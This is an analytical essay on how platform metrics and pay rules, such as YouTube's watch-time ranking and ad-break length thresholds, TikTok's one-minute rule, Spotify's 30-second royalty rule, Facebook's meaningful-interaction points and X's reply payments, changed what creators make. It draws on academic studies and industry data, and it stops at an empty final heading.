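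In another of the paper's examples, the difference between good and poor videos is 3 and choosing carefully costs 2, so a viewer could gain up to 15. The formulas imply a stable outcome in which about 93% of creators make a high effort, although fewer than 4% of viewers choose carefully. A few careful viewers are enough because a creator with an average audience earns 50 units and high effort costs only 2. Even with these values, a market that starts with almost no good videos and almost no careful viewers can collapse.

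This qualifies the clickbait model. Quality can disappear if misleading titles make good videos too hard to recognise, but a small minority of selective viewers can sustain it for everyone. Chujyo and his co-authors suggest that platforms make it easier for viewers to choose, for example through better search and labels. However, their model doesn't include ranking by engagement, so it doesn't show how much this would help on a platform that also rewards tricks.

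None of these models has been properly tested on a real platform, but a simulation in *CHASE* (2026) gives some idea of how creators' adjustments might build up over time. Simulated creators repeatedly rewrote documents to get a higher ranking from an AI model. The ranking model stayed the same, but over 20 rounds the features that earned a high ranking became a worse guide to independently judged quality. The changes in the collection of documents varied a good deal between the six subject areas.

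### Reading an audience-retention graph

YouTube gives creators a detailed picture of how viewers respond to each video. An audience-retention graph shows the length of the video along the bottom and the share of viewers watching each moment up the side. A ten-minute video might look like this:

| Moment | Share watching | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 70% | Three in ten viewers left during the opening |
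| 2:00 to 4:00 | 55% throughout | Those who reached this part watched all of it |
| 5:00 | 35% | Viewers skipped a sponsor's message or left |
| 8:30 | 60% | Viewers jumped to a surprise or replayed it |
| 9:45 | 20% | Viewers left once they sensed the end |

The line can rise again because people skip ahead and replay parts. YouTube's *Measure key moments for audience retention* warns that a spike may also mean a passage was unclear and people had to watch it twice. The guide advises creators with a weak opening to try a different style in the first 30 seconds, or to choose a title and thumbnail that better reflect the video. If viewers stay for a moment late in the video, the guide suggests moving compelling material earlier and making new videos that expand on that moment.

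Before October 2020 the graph was a single line without such labels. When YouTube added them, a designer said the question behind the feature was "What video should I make next?" (Tubefilter, 2020). YouTube therefore meant the graph to influence future videos as well as report on past ones.

The opening has a large effect on watch time because viewers who leave during it watch none of the rest. Suppose 70% of a ten-minute video's viewers are still there after 30 seconds, and an average of 45% of the original viewers are watching over the rest of the video. The average viewing time is about 282 seconds. If a better hook keeps 80% past the opening and the extra viewers then behave like the others, the average rises to about 320 seconds, and only 1.5 of the 38 extra seconds come from the opening itself.

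### A production guide built on the graph

MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson) runs the most-subscribed YouTube channel, which had over 317 million subscribers when Fortune's *Youtube’s MrBeast looks for ‘obsessed’ employees* (2024) reported on his leaked 36-page staff guide. Passionfruit's *‘How to Succeed at MrBeast Production’ Handbook Leaked* dates the guide to about 2022. Willison's *How to succeed in MrBeast production (leaked PDF)* (2024) notes that it is entirely about YouTube as a format. According to the guide, the staff's job is to make "the best YOUTUBE videos possible", as distinct from the funniest, best-looking or highest-quality videos.

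In *How to Succeed in MrBeast Production*, MrBeast names three metrics: the share of people who click after seeing the thumbnail, the average time they watch and the average percentage of the video they see. The first determines what the videos are about. He thinks nobody would click on a video about spending 50 hours in a front yard, but that one about spending 50 hours in ketchup would take similar effort and spread far more widely.

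MrBeast structures his videos to retain viewers. One video kept 39 million of its 60 million viewers past the first minute, which he considered a good result. He guessed that only about 20 million would have stayed without a planned, well-lit opening that matched the title. In a ten-minute video about a man surviving for weeks in the woods, he wants the first three minutes to cover several days, so that viewers already care how long the man will last, whereas a "logical filmmaker" would spend those minutes on the first day.

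Staff then add a spectacle at around three minutes and another at around six, with quick scene changes in between. In contests, viewers have to wait until the end to learn who won. In a video about fireworks, the prices climb from $1 to $100,000 before the world's largest firework goes off, a format he calls "stair stepping". Endings are abrupt, because viewers leave when they sense that a video is finishing. Sponsors' messages used to cause a deep dip in the graph, so he made them part of the entertainment, and the dip became much smaller.

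Making videos as parts of a series does little for each video's retention graph, which doesn't show whether viewers went on to the next part. It helps when a platform counts viewing across a whole session, as YouTube began to do in 2012, or counts return visits. If 1,000 people watch a four-minute first part and 600 watch a four-minute second part, the total is 6,400 minutes. Ending the first part with an unanswered question might raise the second part's audience to 750 and the total to 7,000 minutes, even if the second part is no better. MrBeast, however, avoids using the same format twice in a row because he believes channels that recycle formats for years always die.

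The guide shows how one very successful company chose topics, story order and endings to suit particular metrics. It covers only that company, which can spend more than a million dollars on a video, so it is not evidence of what most creators do.

### Telling craft from manipulation

Many of these techniques may make better videos. Good lighting, a clear opening and fewer dull stretches improve a video for viewers as well as raising the metric. Storytellers held back endings long before anyone could measure audience retention. MrBeast tells staff "We don't fake things", and says viewers who click on a picture of a yellow bouncy castle will feel cheated if they find a red one. He also values a "wow factor" that he cannot track. For one video his team lowered a house into place by crane, although he thought this was arguably a waste of time in terms of the data.

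He sees no conflict between retention and enjoyment. He compares two videos of almost the same length, one with 120 million views and the other with 45 million. People watched the more popular one for 98 seconds longer on average, and he concludes that they liked it much more. He may well be right about these two videos, but YouTube made the same inference in 2012 and later had to correct it with surveys.

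Another passage of the guide fits the model of impulsive viewing better. MrBeast writes that after six minutes people are probably in a "lull", "watching the video without even realizing they are watching a video". Weaker material typically goes in this half, though he insists he doesn't want any of it to be poor. If viewers are barely aware that they are watching, the flat line on the graph is little evidence that they would choose to continue.

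Making viewers wait for an outcome can be craft in one video and manipulation in another, and it may raise retention in both. Waiting to see who wins is much of the pleasure of a contest, but someone with a leaking tap gains nothing by waiting nine minutes to learn which washer to buy.

An experiment could tell the two kinds of delay apart. A platform could show a random half of viewers a marker for when the answer comes, then ask everyone who started the video to rate it. The survey should include those who left early, because people who reach the end are mostly those who liked it. If viewers of the tap video jumped to the marker and gave higher ratings than those without one, the delay would have raised watch time while making the video worse for viewers. If viewers of the contest ignored the marker, or used it and enjoyed the video less, the delay would have been part of what they came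 for.

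## Cases where rules rewarded longer viewing

MrBeast's guide describes how one company plans its videos around watch time and audience retention. Changes to platforms' rules give a broader view because they affect thousands of creators at once. In the table, "causal" means that a researcher compared similar creators, some of whom had more reason than others to respond to the rule. "Before-and-after" means that videos changed around the time of the rule, possibly for other reasons. "Anecdotal" means that the evidence is accounts from creators or companies.

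| Platform and date | Before | After | Evidence on creators' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Suggestions rewarded views | Suggestions rewarded watch time | Before-and-after |
| YouTube, November 2015 | Few creators knew that videos of ten minutes could carry extra advert breaks | A new tool made the rule obvious | Causal |
| YouTube, July 2020 | Extra breaks from ten minutes | Extra breaks from eight minutes | Before-and-after, with anecdotes |
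| TikTok, 2023 | Payment for videos of any length | Payment only for videos over a minute | Anecdotal |
| Spotify, 2024 | Noise tracks earned royalties after 30 seconds of play | Noise tracks must also last two minutes | Anecdotal |
| YouTube, January 2025 | Recommended videos averaged 80 minutes | They averaged 40 minutes | Before-and-after, industry data |

### Animators after YouTube's switch to watch time

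When YouTube's suggestions rewarded views, some people found an easy way to get them. *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?* (Ribes, 2020) describes the "Reply Girls", who from November 2011 posted about five brief video replies a day to very popular videos, using sexualised thumbnails. YouTube displayed such replies prominently next to the originals. Many viewers disliked the replies or left early, but the ranking counted the visits and even the angry comments in the replies' favour. YouTube labelled the replies spam in February 2012, announced in March that it would consider how long people watched, and completed the change in December.

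YouTube also wanted to compete with television. It told creators that people watched more than four billion hours of its videos a month, but that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the site had "a lot of growing to do". It warned them against padding their videos, giving the example of a comedy sketch that drags on a little too long.

That was good advice for someone deciding whether to stretch a sketch, but it did not help people whose work was short to begin with. A 45-second cartoon adds little watch time even if everyone watches it to the end, and an independent animator can't easily make it longer, because each extra minute may take weeks to draw.

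Ribes collected data on 3,376 videos that 25 animation channels posted between 2006 and 2018. The average length was 45 seconds in 2010, three minutes in 2012 and just under ten minutes in 2018. Animators made longer videos partly by drawing less. They gave characters simpler shapes and flat colours, and reduced backgrounds to a few strokes or left them out. Some made "machinima", animation recorded inside a video game such as Minecraft. Others filled their channels with drawing lessons, product reviews and answers to viewers' questions, which need little or no animation.

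Ribes thinks the change damaged animation on YouTube but also credits it with new genres, such as the animated vlog, in which a simply drawn character tells a story from the animator's life. A viewer may like such a story as much as a lavish 45-second film, so the longer videos were not necessarily worse.

The figures are weaker evidence about the 2012 switch than they appear. Only three of the 25 channels posted anything in 2011, and seven did in 2012, so the average changed partly because new channels joined. One channel in the sample spends about three months on each 3D animation, while another, which opened in November 2018, posts two or three Minecraft videos a day. If an animator makes ten three-minute films a year and a gaming channel then adds 100 videos of 12 minutes, the average length rises from three minutes to about 11, even though the animator's films are the same length as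 before.

Ribes also chose the channels from a ranking published in 2019, which leaves out animators who had given up by then. He concludes that animated videos lost reach and that their makers' income fell drastically. But his data record each video's total views up to 2019, so they can't show whether views or income dropped in 2012.

*Understanding the Characteristics of Internet Short Video Sharing* (2007) notes that YouTube had limited ordinary users to ten minutes per video since March 2006, and that some of them cut longer recordings into parts just under the limit. YouTube relaxed this cap in 2010, so videos would probably have become somewhat longer however it ranked them. From 2014, according to Ribes, videos also had to last at least a minute to earn advertising money. The share of the animators' videos under a minute fell from 13.5% in 2014 to 3.1% in 2018.

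*Web Video in Numbers* (2017) found that YouTube videos had become longer in recent years, while the median length on Vimeo, another video site, had fallen slightly. Faster internet connections or better cameras alone should have lengthened videos on both sites, so the cause was probably specific to YouTube, though not necessarily the ranking. Creators interviewed for Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* wanted more watch time, but longer videos also let them show more adverts. An executive at a digital video network told the trade publication that 10 to 16 minutes had become the "sweet spot".

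### The ten-minute rule for advert breaks

The advertising rule gave creators a reason to make videos at least ten minutes long. Shorter videos could have only one advert break, while videos that reached ten minutes could have as many as their creators allowed. YouTube then decided which breaks to fill. The economist Anna Kerkhof cites an informal estimate that creators earned roughly $3 to $5 per thousand views for each advert. At that rate, a video with 100,000 views would earn $300 to $500 from one advert and $900 to $1,500 from three, if YouTube filled every break and nobody left because of the adverts.

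For years, few creators knew about the rule, because the box for adding ad breaks appeared only when a video was long enough. In November 2015 YouTube introduced a tool that always displayed the option and let creators drag breaks along a timeline. The rule didn't change, but many creators discovered it at about the same time.

Kerkhof (2024) used this discovery in *Advertising and Content Differentiation* to study how creators respond to the chance to show more adverts. The paper's 2021 draft details the method. She collected data on about 1.35 million videos posted between January 2013 and January 2017 by 15,877 German YouTubers who had typically made videos shorter than ten minutes before the tool arrived. Her main analysis covers the 10,599 who showed adverts, with just over a million videos.

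Video lengths changed as the rule would predict. Before November 2015, the creators' videos were no more common just above ten minutes than just below. Afterwards, the number just past ten minutes spiked, mainly among creators whose videos were already fairly close to that length. The share of videos lasting 10 to 14 minutes rose among YouTubers who showed adverts but not among those who showed none. A general taste for longer videos, or a change in ranking, would probably have affected both groups and would not have produced a spike just past ten minutes.

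Kerkhof also asked a harder question, whether the chance to show more adverts changed what the videos were about. She compared creators by the length of their typical video before the tool arrived, rather than by whether they later made longer videos, because people who care more about money may choose different topics anyway. Someone who usually made nine-minute videos needed one more minute to qualify for extra breaks, while someone who made three-minute videos needed seven. If these creators did not know about the rule beforehand, they had not chosen their usual length because of it.

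Economists call such a measure an instrument. It affects who gets the extra breaks but should have no other effect on their choice of topics. Kerkhof compared topics before and after November 2015 and counted creators as having gained access to extra breaks if the share of their videos lasting 10 to 14 minutes rose by at least five percentage points. Each additional minute of a creator's earlier typical length had two effects:

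- It made the creator about 2.9 percentage points more likely to gain access.
- It made the creator's later videos about 0.6 percentage points less likely to cover a mainstream topic.

If the second effect came entirely from the first, the effect of access on topics is

−0.6 ÷ 0.029 ≈ −21 percentage points

Kerkhof's published estimate is that the share of mainstream videos fell by about 20 percentage points. In a German summary, *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* ("Advertising and topic diversity on YouTube", 2024), she gives a fall of 22.6 points from a starting share of 44.8%, so mainstream videos became about half as common among the creators concerned. The estimate applies to creators who crossed the threshold because they were already close to it. It gives little information about those who would have made long videos anyway or who had no interest in more adverts.

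Kerkhof used the keywords that creators attach to their videos to decide what was mainstream. For each month and category, she ranked the keywords by views and counted the top 1% as mainstream. In science and technology in April 2015, for example, the top 1% of 13,555 keywords accounted for 45% of views, and the most viewed was "diy". Her examples of mainstream content include gaming and make-up tutorials.

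The mainstream share of creators' videos fell mostly because they added other videos. Creators who gained access to extra ad breaks posted about two more videos a month, while their number of mainstream videos fell only slightly. The change came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had more to gain from each advert.

Kerkhof argues that adverts deter viewers much as a higher price would. Viewers of a make-up tutorial with four breaks can easily find another with one, but viewers of a channel about restoring old clocks have fewer alternatives. A creator who wants to show more adverts therefore has a reason to choose a topic with less competition. Creators with access to extra breaks did move away from the topics that most other YouTubers covered. They also had fewer distinct commenters relative to the number of comments, which suggests a more loyal audience.

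The result depends heavily on the instrument. A direct comparison of creators who lengthened their videos with those who did not shows essentially no difference in topics. Kerkhof attributes this to bias of the kind her method is meant to remove, and two checks support her. The earlier length of creators' videos had no clear effect on their topics before November 2015, and almost none among YouTubers without adverts. The cut-off for counting a keyword as mainstream is more worrying. The effect was much smaller and could have been chance when she counted only the top 0.5% of keywords, and it was about a third larger when she counted the top 2%. The evidence that creators changed the length of their videos is therefore firmer than the exact figure for topics.

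A rule that made longer videos more profitable seems to have led some creators towards less crowded subjects, which complicates the common worry that chasing revenue makes all videos alike. Viewers with unusual interests probably gained from that, though everyone had to sit through more adverts. In a sample of videos lasting ten minutes or longer, the average number of advert breaks rose from 0.86 to 1.04.

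Viewers' responses were mixed. For creators who gained access to extra advert breaks, likes fell by about four percentage points from 91% of ratings, while views seem to have risen. Viewers may have disliked the adverts rather than the videos, and views may have risen because YouTube promoted videos that earned it more money. Kerkhof did not estimate whether viewers were better or worse off overall.

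### From ten minutes to eight

In July 2020 YouTube lowered the minimum video length for mid-roll ads to eight minutes. In a notice quoted by 9to5Google, the company told creators it would turn on the extra ad breaks for all eligible videos, including those where creators had previously refused them. Creators who didn't want the breaks had to opt out.

Lam (2024), in *Advertising-funded Attention Markets and Antitrust*, studied 3.5 million videos from 10,107 English-language channels with at least a million subscribers each. Some creators' videos clustered just above the advertising rule's length threshold, both before and after it fell from ten minutes to eight in July 2020. This is good evidence that they were responding to the rule, because no other known reason to prefer eight minutes appeared at that time. However, the rule changed for everyone at once, so this is only a before-and-after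 comparison.

In Digiday's *YouTube’s lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers*, unnamed publishers admitted that some channels had stretched clips or replayed them at the end to reach ten minutes, and that viewers complained in the comments. One publisher welcomed the lower requirement because making 20% less material was "not insignificant". McGregor's *YouTube Creators Set to Earn Extra Income with Change to Ads* describes how tedious it is to find another 60 seconds for a video that is perfect at nine minutes.

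This padding differs from the kind YouTube warned against in 2012, when extra minutes helped a video only if people watched them. Under the advertising rule, a creator could benefit from a tenth minute that nobody watched, because it allowed more ad breaks in the first nine. Revenue could still rise even though audience retention would fall.

Lam also estimated how an extra break affects a video's views. He compared videos up to 30 seconds above and below the threshold, using only creators who did not adjust their videos' lengths to it, such as the BBC's news channel. An additional break in the middle of a video reduced views by about 14%. This estimate is uncertain, because when Lam narrowed the range to ten seconds, it fell to about 4% and could have been due to chance.

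Most creators would still have a reason to add ad breaks even if they lost 14% of viewers. One publisher told Digiday that the breaks typically raise a video's revenue by about 50%. If that figure doesn't already account for lost viewers, revenue would still rise by about 29% (1.5 × 0.86 = 1.29).

Lam's result and Kerkhof's finding that views rose could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Lam compared videos of almost the same length from the same channels, while the creators in Kerkhof's study also changed their topics and posted more often. Extra adverts could drive some viewers away while the new topics attracted others.

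The eight-minute threshold for mid-roll adverts is still in force, according to YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos*. YouTube's systems favour breaks at natural pauses, where more viewers stay, and are less likely to fill breaks that fall mid-sentence. YouTube can now also show image adverts beside videos of two to eight minutes, and two adverts in a row on videos of at least five minutes. These options make the eight-minute mark matter less than the ten-minute mark did in 2015, but they add a smaller incentive to reach five.

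YouTube's paid plan, which shows subscribers no adverts, rewards length in another way. EMARKETER's *Long-form YouTube is becoming a serious TV-equivalent media buy* explains that creators share the subscription money according to watch time. Their share doesn't jump when a video reaches a particular length, and padding a video earns more from subscribers only if they watch the extra material.

### TikTok's one-minute rule

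TikTok's first large payment scheme for creators, the Creator Fund, began in 2020 and did not require videos to be at least a minute long. In February 2023 the company introduced the Creativity Program, which paid only for original videos longer than a minute. It closed the old fund in the United States, Britain, France and Germany that December. In 2024 it renamed the new scheme the Creator Rewards Program and listed watch time among the things it would reward.

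The one-minute rule creates an even sharper cutoff than YouTube's did. A 59-second video earns nothing from the programme, but adding two seconds makes it eligible. On YouTube, a nine-minute video could still carry one ad break. Creators have described slowing down their stories, adding introductions or holding back an answer to reach the required length. A cook who can show a recipe in 40 seconds has a reason to stretch the video past a minute with details viewers don't need.

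These accounts are anecdotal and do not show how much the rule lengthened videos in general. TikTok had raised its maximum length from one minute to three in 2021 and to ten in 2022, so longer videos were likely to become more common even without the rule. Some videos, such as a history lesson that would make little sense in 40 seconds, also benefit from the extra time.

A study like Kerkhof's would be possible, because creators needed at least 10,000 followers to join. If videos from creators just above that number clustered at 61 seconds and videos from those just below it did not, the payments would be the likely cause. The comparison would have to allow for creators who might lengthen their videos in preparation for qualifying.

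### Spotify's 30-second rule

The music service Spotify pays royalties on a play only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. A three-minute play earns no more than a 31-second one. The rule therefore rewards musicians for keeping listeners for 30 seconds and for making short tracks, so that another can start sooner.

The musicologist Hubert Léveillé Gauvin measured 303 songs that reached the American top ten between 1986 and 2015, and found that introductions fell from an average of more than 20 seconds to about five. He attributes this to songs competing for attention and listeners being able to skip them more easily than before. Spotify's rule that a play counts only after a minimum listening time may have added to that pressure, since a singer who waits 25 seconds to begin may lose the listener before the play counts. Many people blame the rule for the shorter introductions, but it cannot have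 caused most of a decline that began in the 1980s, because Spotify did not open in the United States until 2011. Léveillé Gauvin's figures do not isolate the rule's effect.

The link with payment is much more direct for recordings of rain, fans and white noise. People often play these for hours while they sleep, and barely notice where one track ends and the next begins. An uploader can therefore cut the same hour of rain into pieces of any length:

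| Length of each track | Paid plays per hour |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 30 |
| 31 seconds | 116 |

An hour of rain sounds split into 31-second tracks earns almost six times as many paid plays as an hour of three-minute songs, though the splitting doesn't change what the listener hears. Spotify mostly divides a pool of money according to each recording's share of plays, so the extra plays reduce what musicians receive.

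In November 2023 Spotify announced that noise recordings would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties from 2024, and that it would pay less for a play of noise than for a play of music. If a noise play were worth a fifth of a music play, an hour of two-minute noise tracks would earn as much as six songs. The company said that some uploaders had been cutting tracks short to collect more payments. That is credible, given how much they stood to gain, but the claim comes from the company that wrote both rules, and it does not show how common the practice was. The new minimum reduces the incentive to cut tracks short but does not remove it, because two-minute noise tracks would still earn twice as much as four-minute ones for the same listening time.

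### When YouTube recommended shorter videos

A recent case on YouTube ran in the opposite direction. Tubefilter's *Little Dot’s new data digs into YouTube viewer habits across video lengths* (2026) reports figures from Little Dot Studios, which produces and distributes videos and manages more than 800 YouTube channels. These figures are industry data, not the result of an independent study.

In 2023 and 2024, videos longer than two hours did unusually well on those channels. Many were compilations or marathons of old episodes, which fans watched like a television box set. On average, a two-hour video earned 100 times as much as a 20-minute one, although it was only six times as long. Channels with devoted fans and large archives were the most likely to make marathons, so these figures don't show that any creator could have multiplied her income by joining six videos together.

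Little Dot says that a major update to YouTube's recommendations in January 2025 cut the average length of recommended videos from 80 minutes to 40. Within three months, viewing of videos over two hours had fallen by more than 90% from its 2024 average. The company says creators had to make shorter videos to keep the same audience, but Tubefilter gives no figures for how many did.

A change in recommendations is a plausible cause of the fall, because viewers' tastes rarely shift that much in three months. But the size of the change is hard to judge. The average length of YouTube's most popular videos was also falling, from about 35 minutes in December 2024 to 28 the following May, and the recommendations may partly have followed what people were choosing. Tubefilter does not explain how Little Dot measured the length of recommended videos, and the change would have affected channels that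 had invested heavily in marathons more than most.

If the figures are roughly right, YouTube stopped promoting very long videos while they were producing a great deal of viewing and advertising. It may have judged that viewers were less satisfied with them, or found that shorter videos kept people on the site longer in total. Little Dot's data director, Graham Swallow, called the result "a return to the norm". He advised creators not to rely too heavily on any one length, because the platform's incentives can change quickly.

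## Cases where ranking or pay rewarded reactions

Rules that reward comments, shares and replies can change the tone of what people make, because annoying someone is an easy way to get a reply. The best-documented example is Facebook's ranking change of January 2018, made after the company had promoted video for several years.

### Facebook's push for video

From 2014, Facebook promoted videos that played automatically as people scrolled. In 2016 it agreed to pay media companies and celebrities more than $50 million for live broadcasts, and Mark Zuckerberg said he would not be surprised if most of what people saw on Facebook was video within five years. Many publishers relied on Facebook for readers, so they made more video.

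In September 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average viewing time of videos for about two years. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of by everyone who played the video. Suppose 1,000 people play a video for a total of 6,000 seconds, and 600 of them watch for at least three seconds. The true average is six seconds, but Facebook's method gives ten, which is 67% too high. Facebook told one advertising firm that it had probably overstated the average by between 60% and 80%.

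Advertisers who sued alleged that the error was between 150% and 900% and that Facebook had known about it for more than a year. An overstatement of 900% would mean only one person in ten stayed for three seconds. Facebook denied hiding the error and settled the case in 2019 for $40 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Mashable dismissed writers and hired video producers in 2016, and Mic, Vocativ and MTV News did the same in 2017. Some journalists blamed the lost jobs on Facebook's figures, which had overstated average viewing time. The figures may well have influenced publishers' plans in 2015 and early 2016, but most of the best-known layoffs came months after Facebook had admitted the error. Publishers could also see the number of views, which the error did not inflate. They had other reasons to make video too, since advertisers paid more for it and Facebook promoted it. Nobody has compared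 newsrooms that relied on the faulty average with similar ones that did not, so the evidence that it caused the layoffs is anecdotal.

### Points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced a major update to News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the new aim as "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected the update to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

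The loss of 50 million hours a day that Nick Clegg later cited mostly predates this change. Facebook (2018) reported it in its results for the last quarter of 2017, when it had begun showing fewer viral videos. WGBH (2018) put the fall at about 5% of total time, which is roughly two minutes a day for each daily user. Advertising revenue that quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier, so Facebook could easily absorb the loss.

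Facebook also had a commercial motive that it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to report in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people were posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee mentioned both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

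Facebook put the new aim into practice by scoring "meaningful social interactions", which its staff called MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The score replaced time spent with another engagement metric, which did not account for whether a comment was friendly.

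The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as expected, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

### How publishers and parties responded

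In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed. At 30 points for each comment and five for each share, those comments and shares would count the same as 545,000 likes, before any adjustment for interactions between strangers. BuzzFeed struggled to find an audience for its posts about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

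He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously and wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish political party had told them its social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told Facebook that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but that "you use what works".

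These accounts of creators changing their work to suit a metric are unusually direct, but they are anecdotal. The 80% is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Stars and Stripes (2021), in a reprint from the *Washington Post*, described an outside analysis of Polish parties' official pages that gave mixed results. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be among the most widely shared. But the opposition Civic Platform seems to have turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. The analysis did not cover unofficial pages, where parties fought much of the campaign.

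Wider studies also had mixed results. Parties' Facebook posts in 12 countries were more negative in the 2019 European election campaign than in 2014, but the migrant crisis and the Brexit vote also happened between the two campaigns. Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) coded 8,153 party posts from the 2019 campaign. Negative posts attracted more shares, but parties published fewer of them than positive or neutral ones, so the Polish party's 80% was not typical.

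For news, however, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports that in six countries negative posts, especially about politics, drew fewer reactions and comments than others, and no more shares. This may be because some negative news, such as a report of a fatal crash, gives readers nothing to argue about, in which case Facebook's points rewarded arguments more than bad news.

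The change may also have made a larger share of posts political. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They compared the political share of those posts with a forecast of what it would have been without the change. The share was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth, while the number of political posts hardly changed. If 18 of every 100 posts would otherwise have been political, the first-year increase corresponds to a fall in non-political posts from 82 to about 69.

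Zaman and his co-authors suggest that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But their data cover what pages published, not what appeared in people's feeds, so the result fits better with recipe and hobby pages posting less because fewer people saw their posts. The researchers also warn that elections, the pandemic and Facebook's other changes could have affected the figures.

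### Facebook's reply and its later changes

The *Journal* published its article in September 2021, and Clegg responded in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and pointed out that a proposed fix can have drawbacks of its own. In an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook defended the 2018 change as based on research into well-being and said it had since refined the change. The company accepted that people would see more posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but argued that one platform's ranking could not explain polarisation across society, which began rising in the United States decades before social media.

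That is a good argument against the claim that Facebook caused America's divisions, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint from publishers, parties and Facebook's own staff that the points made it worthwhile to post angrier material.

Facebook's response to proposed fixes is more damaging. Its ranking boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a long chain of reshares. In tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. After briefing Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

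Facebook had introduced its meaningful social interactions (MSI) score to improve well-being, but two years later a possible fall in MSI was a reason to reject a fix. Zuckerberg could have meant that he did not want people to interact less with their friends, but by then his staff had warned him that the score also rose when strangers quarrelled.

Facebook did gradually change the weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, give these values, measured in likes:

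| Behaviour | At first | From September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0 |
| "Love" or "sad" reaction | 5 | 2 |
| "Haha" or "wow" reaction | 5 | 1.5 |
| Comment of a single character | 15 | 0 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the article's headline singled out anger when the extra weight had applied to all five new emoji. The totals support that objection. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. They mattered more on particular posts. Facebook's researchers found them much more often on misinformation and abuse.

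In July 2019, Facebook staff proposed reducing the weight of some emoji, more than a year before the company set the weight of "angry" to zero. After that change, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. The company had gained nothing measurable from the delay, which looks more like excessive caution than a profitable choice.

Penalties also did not work on the highest-scoring posts. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion. A penalty that halved such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

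According to Facebook's log of changes, *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), the company began testing a lower weight for predicted comments and shares on political posts in August 2021 and applied the change worldwide in July 2022. People in the tests said they saw less content that they did not find valuable. In 2023 Facebook gave more weight to survey answers. It changed direction again in January 2025, and in *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025) Meta promises to treat political posts more like other posts. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025), Iyer, a former Meta researcher, asked whether this meant restoring the old reward for comments and shares, but Meta's policy page does not give the weights.

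### Paying for replies on X

In July 2023 X began to pay creators a share of the revenue from adverts shown among the replies to their posts. Only views by paying subscribers counted. Creators earned nothing from people who read a post and scrolled past, so their income depended on drawing subscribers into the replies, which a false claim could do by starting an argument.

Users soon complained about obvious bait, such as arithmetic problems with disputed answers or deliberately wrong statements about films. In October 2023 X stopped paying for posts that its volunteer fact-checkers had corrected. A year later the BBC interviewed people who said they earned hundreds or thousands of dollars from posts about the American election that included false claims and AI-generated images. Some belonged to groups whose members reshared one another's posts.

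In November 2024, X stopped basing payments on adverts shown among the replies and began basing them on subscribers' overall engagement. This removed the special reward for replies, but an angry reply from a subscriber still counted as engagement. A year later, X began showing the country in which each account was based, and reporters found that some popular accounts posing as American political supporters were in Asia, Africa or eastern Europe. Payments are a plausible motive, since a few hundred dollars buys more in Bangladesh than in the United States, but an account's location alone doesn't prove it.

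X changed its rules several more times in 2026. In January it shifted payment towards views in subscribers' home feeds and banned outside apps that paid people, often in cryptocurrency, to post on X. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, blamed these apps for a surge in AI-written replies. In March X said it would suspend creators from the payment scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of war without labelling them. In November it added labels for reply bait, which affect ranking but not pay.

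The evidence that payments caused the bait is anecdotal, and X's ranking could also explain it. The ranking already gave a reply far more weight than a like when the payments began, so people who wanted only attention also had a reason to provoke replies. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar creators who could and could not be paid.

### AI content made to collect payments

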